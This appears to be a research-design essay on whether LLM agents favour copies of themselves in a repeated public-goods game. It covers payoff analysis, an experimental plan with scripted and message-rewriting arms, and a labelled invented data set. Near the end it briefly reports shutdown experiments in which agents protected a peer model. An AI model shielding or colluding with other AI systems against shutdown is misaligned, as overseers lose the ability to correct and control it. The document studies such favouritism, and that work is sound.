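Even when a partner's similarity increases cooperation, the motive may be selfish. Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, had nine models play a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma. Without any mention of similarity, all but the old GPT-4o defected almost every time. The researchers then gave each model a score for how similarly it and the other player made decisions. Six of the nine always defected when the score was 0 per cent and always cooperated when it was 100 per cent. Their written reasoning was mostly about their own payoff and rarely about the welfare of both players. They expected a similar player to make the same choice, which made cooperation look profitable.

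Za, Panos and Čuhel reached the same conclusion in *Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents*, based on more than 200,000 decisions by seven models. An agent cooperated as much with a stranger whose choices matched its own as with a copy of itself.

### What could pass for favouritism

An agent that gives more to a copy of itself may do so because it was told that its partner is a copy. If so, it may care about the partner, or it may only expect the partner to choose as it does.

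An agent may also recognise a familiar style, but the evidence is mixed. Long and Teplica cite one study in which models could distinguish their own text from others' and another that found no consistent self-recognition. Del Giudice and colleagues found that models assign slightly higher probability to messages from their own family, but the difference was far too small to explain the voting blocs.

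Two copies can also do well together because they make the same moves, even if neither favours the other. A model that always contributes 9 credits treats every partner identically, but the pair contributes 18 when it meets a copy and 12 when it meets a model that always contributes 3. When agents respond to each other, the effect can build up. If an agent answers 6 credits with 7, contributions will climb if its partner also responds by giving more, and stall if its partner answers 7 with 5.

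Finally, the copy may just be a better partner. A capable model may keep its promises and explain its plans clearly, so agents from every family, including its own copies, give it more.

### The game

In each round, two agents hold 10 credits each and put any whole number of them into a joint job. The job multiplies the total by 1.5 and splits the result equally. If an agent contributes c credits and its partner p, the agent ends the round with

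10 − c + 0.75(c + p)

For each credit an agent contributes, it gets 0.75 back, so it loses 0.25 whatever the partner does. The partner also gets 0.75, so the pair gains 0.5. The table shows the agent's earnings in the extreme cases.

| | Partner gives 10 | Partner gives 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent gives 10 | 15 | 7.5 |
| Agent gives 0 | 17.5 | 10 |

Keeping everything is therefore the better choice in each column, yet two agents that both keep everything earn 10 each instead of 15.

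This changes if the agent expects its partner to think as it does. Kundu and colleagues represent this expectation as b, the probability that the partner makes the same change of plan as the agent. In this game, a contributed credit then returns 0.75 + 0.75b on average, which exceeds 1 when b is above one third. An entirely selfish agent that believes it is playing a copy could therefore contribute everything. Philosophers dispute whether that is rational, because the agent's choice doesn't cause the partner's, but for the experiment it is enough that some models reason this way.

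### The experiment

The main experiment independently varies the partner's actual model and what the other agent, called the focal agent, is told about it. The partner runs on either the same model as the focal agent or a different one. The focal agent reads "Your partner runs on the same model as you", "Your partner runs on a different model from yours" or neither sentence. The statements leave out model names because the focal agent could also react to a model's reputation. The partner never sees these statements, so they can affect its behaviour only through what the focal agent does.

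The main experiment repeats these six combinations with focal agents from six families, which makes 36 cells. Six is the smallest number of families that can give a significant result if they all shift in the same direction. Each cell has 36 runs, for a total of 1,296. That is enough to detect a difference of one credit between two cells if the standard deviation across runs is 1.5 credits.

To assign partners from other families, the researcher sorts the six families into two groups of three. Each family meets the other two in its group and one counterpart from the other group, with 12 runs per cell for each partner. Every family then serves as the partner equally often, both for copies of itself and for other models. If one model is an especially good partner, it raises both averages by the same amount, so the overall comparison between copies and other models stays fair.

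A run lasts ten rounds, but the agents aren't told this, because some models stop contributing in the last round if they are told which one it is. In each round, both agents contribute, see both contributions and then send each other one short message. The focal agent makes its first contribution before any contact, so the partner's actual model cannot affect it. If first contributions differ between runs with a copy as the partner and runs with another model by more than chance would explain, there is a mistake in the harness.

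The main outcome is the focal agent's average contribution in rounds 2 to 10, not the pair's total. The prompt contains only the rules, with no instruction to be selfish or generous. A pilot should check that contributions usually fall well between 0 and 10, since agents that already give nothing can't give less to an outsider. After the last round, the program asks the focal agent whether it thinks its partner ran on the same model, because the agent may not believe the statement, which is false in half the runs that include one.

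Two additional arms separate explanations that the main experiment cannot.

- In the scripted arm, the partner's ten contributions come from a recorded game, and the focal agent sees the whole list before it starts. The partner sends no messages. The agent has nothing to predict and cannot influence the partner, so expecting a copy to match its choices gives it no reason to contribute. Each list appears once with each of the three statements, for 648 runs in all.
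- In the rewriting arm, a model from a seventh family rewrites every message, keeping the offers and arguments but replacing the style. The focal agent gets no statement about its partner. With same and different partners for six families, this takes 432 runs.

The researcher should check the rewriting by training a classifier to guess which model originally wrote each rewritten message. If the classifier is right much more often than chance, the agents might also be able to tell. The rewriting model could also make every message friendlier, so the researcher should measure how much more agents favour copies of themselves than other models, and compare that gap with and without rewriting.

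### What each explanation predicts

| Explanation | Main experiment | Extra arm |
|---|---|---|
| Regard for a partner that the agent believes is a copy | "Same" raises contributions from round 1, whichever model the partner runs on | The effect remains when the agent knows the partner's contributions in advance |
| Expecting a copy to make the same choice | "Same" raises contributions from round 1, whichever model the partner runs on | The effect disappears when the agent knows the partner's contributions in advance |
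| Recognising a familiar style | Real copies get more from round 2, even without a statement | Rewriting the messages removes the gap |
| Copies making the same moves | Real copies get more from round 2, even without a statement | The gap survives rewriting |
| A more capable partner | All families give more to the same few models, with no gap between copies and other models on average | Rewriting changes little, unless clear writing was the advantage |

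Several of these can be true at once. For example, an agent might recognise a copy by its style and then expect it to make the same choice.

### An invented data set

All the results in this subsection are invented to show how the analysis would work. The table gives the focal agents' average contributions across the six families.

| Statement (invented data) | Round 1, copy | Round 1, other model | Rounds 2–10, copy | Rounds 2–10, other model |
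|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.0 | 5.1 | 6.0 | 5.0 |
| "Same model" | 6.6 | 6.5 | 7.5 | 6.5 |
| "Different model" | 4.5 | 4.6 | 5.5 | 4.5 |

In a simpler study, researchers would tell every agent the truth and compare copies with other models. They would find contributions of 7.5 and 4.5 and might conclude that agents reward their own model with three extra credits. The full table shows that this gap has two sources. Changing the statement from "different" to "same" adds 2 credits, whichever model the partner runs on, and changing the actual model from a different one to a copy adds 1 credit, whatever the statement. Compared with no statement, "same" adds 1.5 credits and "different" removes 0.5, so most of the statement's effect comes from agents giving more to supposed copies rather than less to supposed outsiders. The first-round figures show no gap between real copies and other models,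 as they should.

In the scripted arm, agents give 2.1 credits with no statement, 2.2 after "same" and 2.0 after "different". The statement's effect falls from 2 credits to 0.2, with a 95 per cent interval from about −0.1 to 0.5. Agents have plenty of room to give more to a supposed copy, so the low contributions can't explain the drop. Regard for a copy therefore accounts for at most a small part of the 2-credit effect. Agents gave more because they expected something from the partner, either the same choice in the same round or a favour returned later. A one-round version of the game would separate those two expectations.

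The remaining credit depends on the partner's actual model. This effect ranges from 2.6 credits for family A to −0.4 for family F. But agents from other families also give A more than they give their other partners, and they give F less. Once the researcher subtracts each model's general appeal as a partner, the gap is 1.0 for A and 0.6 for F, and all six families fall between 0.6 and 1.4. A's original gap was large mainly because A is a good partner, not because its copies especially favour each other. Capability explains much of the difference between families but not the average gap.

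Rewriting the messages reduces that gap from 1.0 to 0.9. The interval for the change runs from a drop of 0.5 to a rise of 0.3, so style could account for up to half of the gap, but we have no evidence that it does.

The remaining explanation is that copies make the same moves, which we can test with the logs. If agents give more to copies because they favour them, pairs of copies should do better than other pairs even after a poor start. If copies only respond to each other's moves in the same way, a poor start should lower what both give. In the invented logs, copies that both began by giving 3 credits or fewer gave 2.4 on average afterwards, while agents from the same families gave 3.1 to other models after an equally poor start. Copies did better overall only because most pairs of copies started well.

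A company with these results could remove two of the three credits by not telling agents which model their partner runs on, which Del Giudice and colleagues also recommend. It would have to mix models to remove the third.

### What the design leaves open

The game has no third party, so an agent can be generous to a copy but can't take anything from an outsider to benefit it, which is what people usually fear from favouritism. A version in which one agent divides credits between a copy and a different model would test this more directly. Larger groups may also behave differently. Kundu and colleagues found that similarity produced much less cooperation in a game with more than two players, but labels were enough to form blocs in Del Giudice and colleagues' groups.

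Ten rounds also provide little evidence about agents that work together for months. Such agents could learn from experience which colleagues think as they do, and they would have favours to repay. In the shutdown experiments, agents protected a peer more when they had a good history with it, but the researchers had written that history as a short summary. Building a real history would take weeks per run, so most researchers could not do 36 runs per cell.

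If agents treat a partner differently when told it runs on the same model, they may be responding to the word "same" rather than to the shared model. Kundu and colleagues found that Gemini and Claude models cooperated more when similarity scores were high, even when the prompt said the scores came from dice or coin tosses. Agents might respond just as strongly to "Your partner is also in the blue group", or take any mention of similarity as a hint that they should cooperate. Adding statements about colour groups would test the first possibility but would do little to test the second.

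The size of the effect may also depend on the stakes. *More at Stake* (2026) found that cooperation in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma changed with the scale of the payoffs and the language of the prompt. When no payoff was above 1, all five models tested cooperated more with a selfish persona than with a cooperative one. An agent that shares 10 imaginary credits with a copy of itself might act differently when handling a client's money.

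The "same" partner in this design is an exact copy of the agent. Two successive versions of a developer's model might treat each other as copies or as unrelated models. Testing this would require including such pairs in the experiment.
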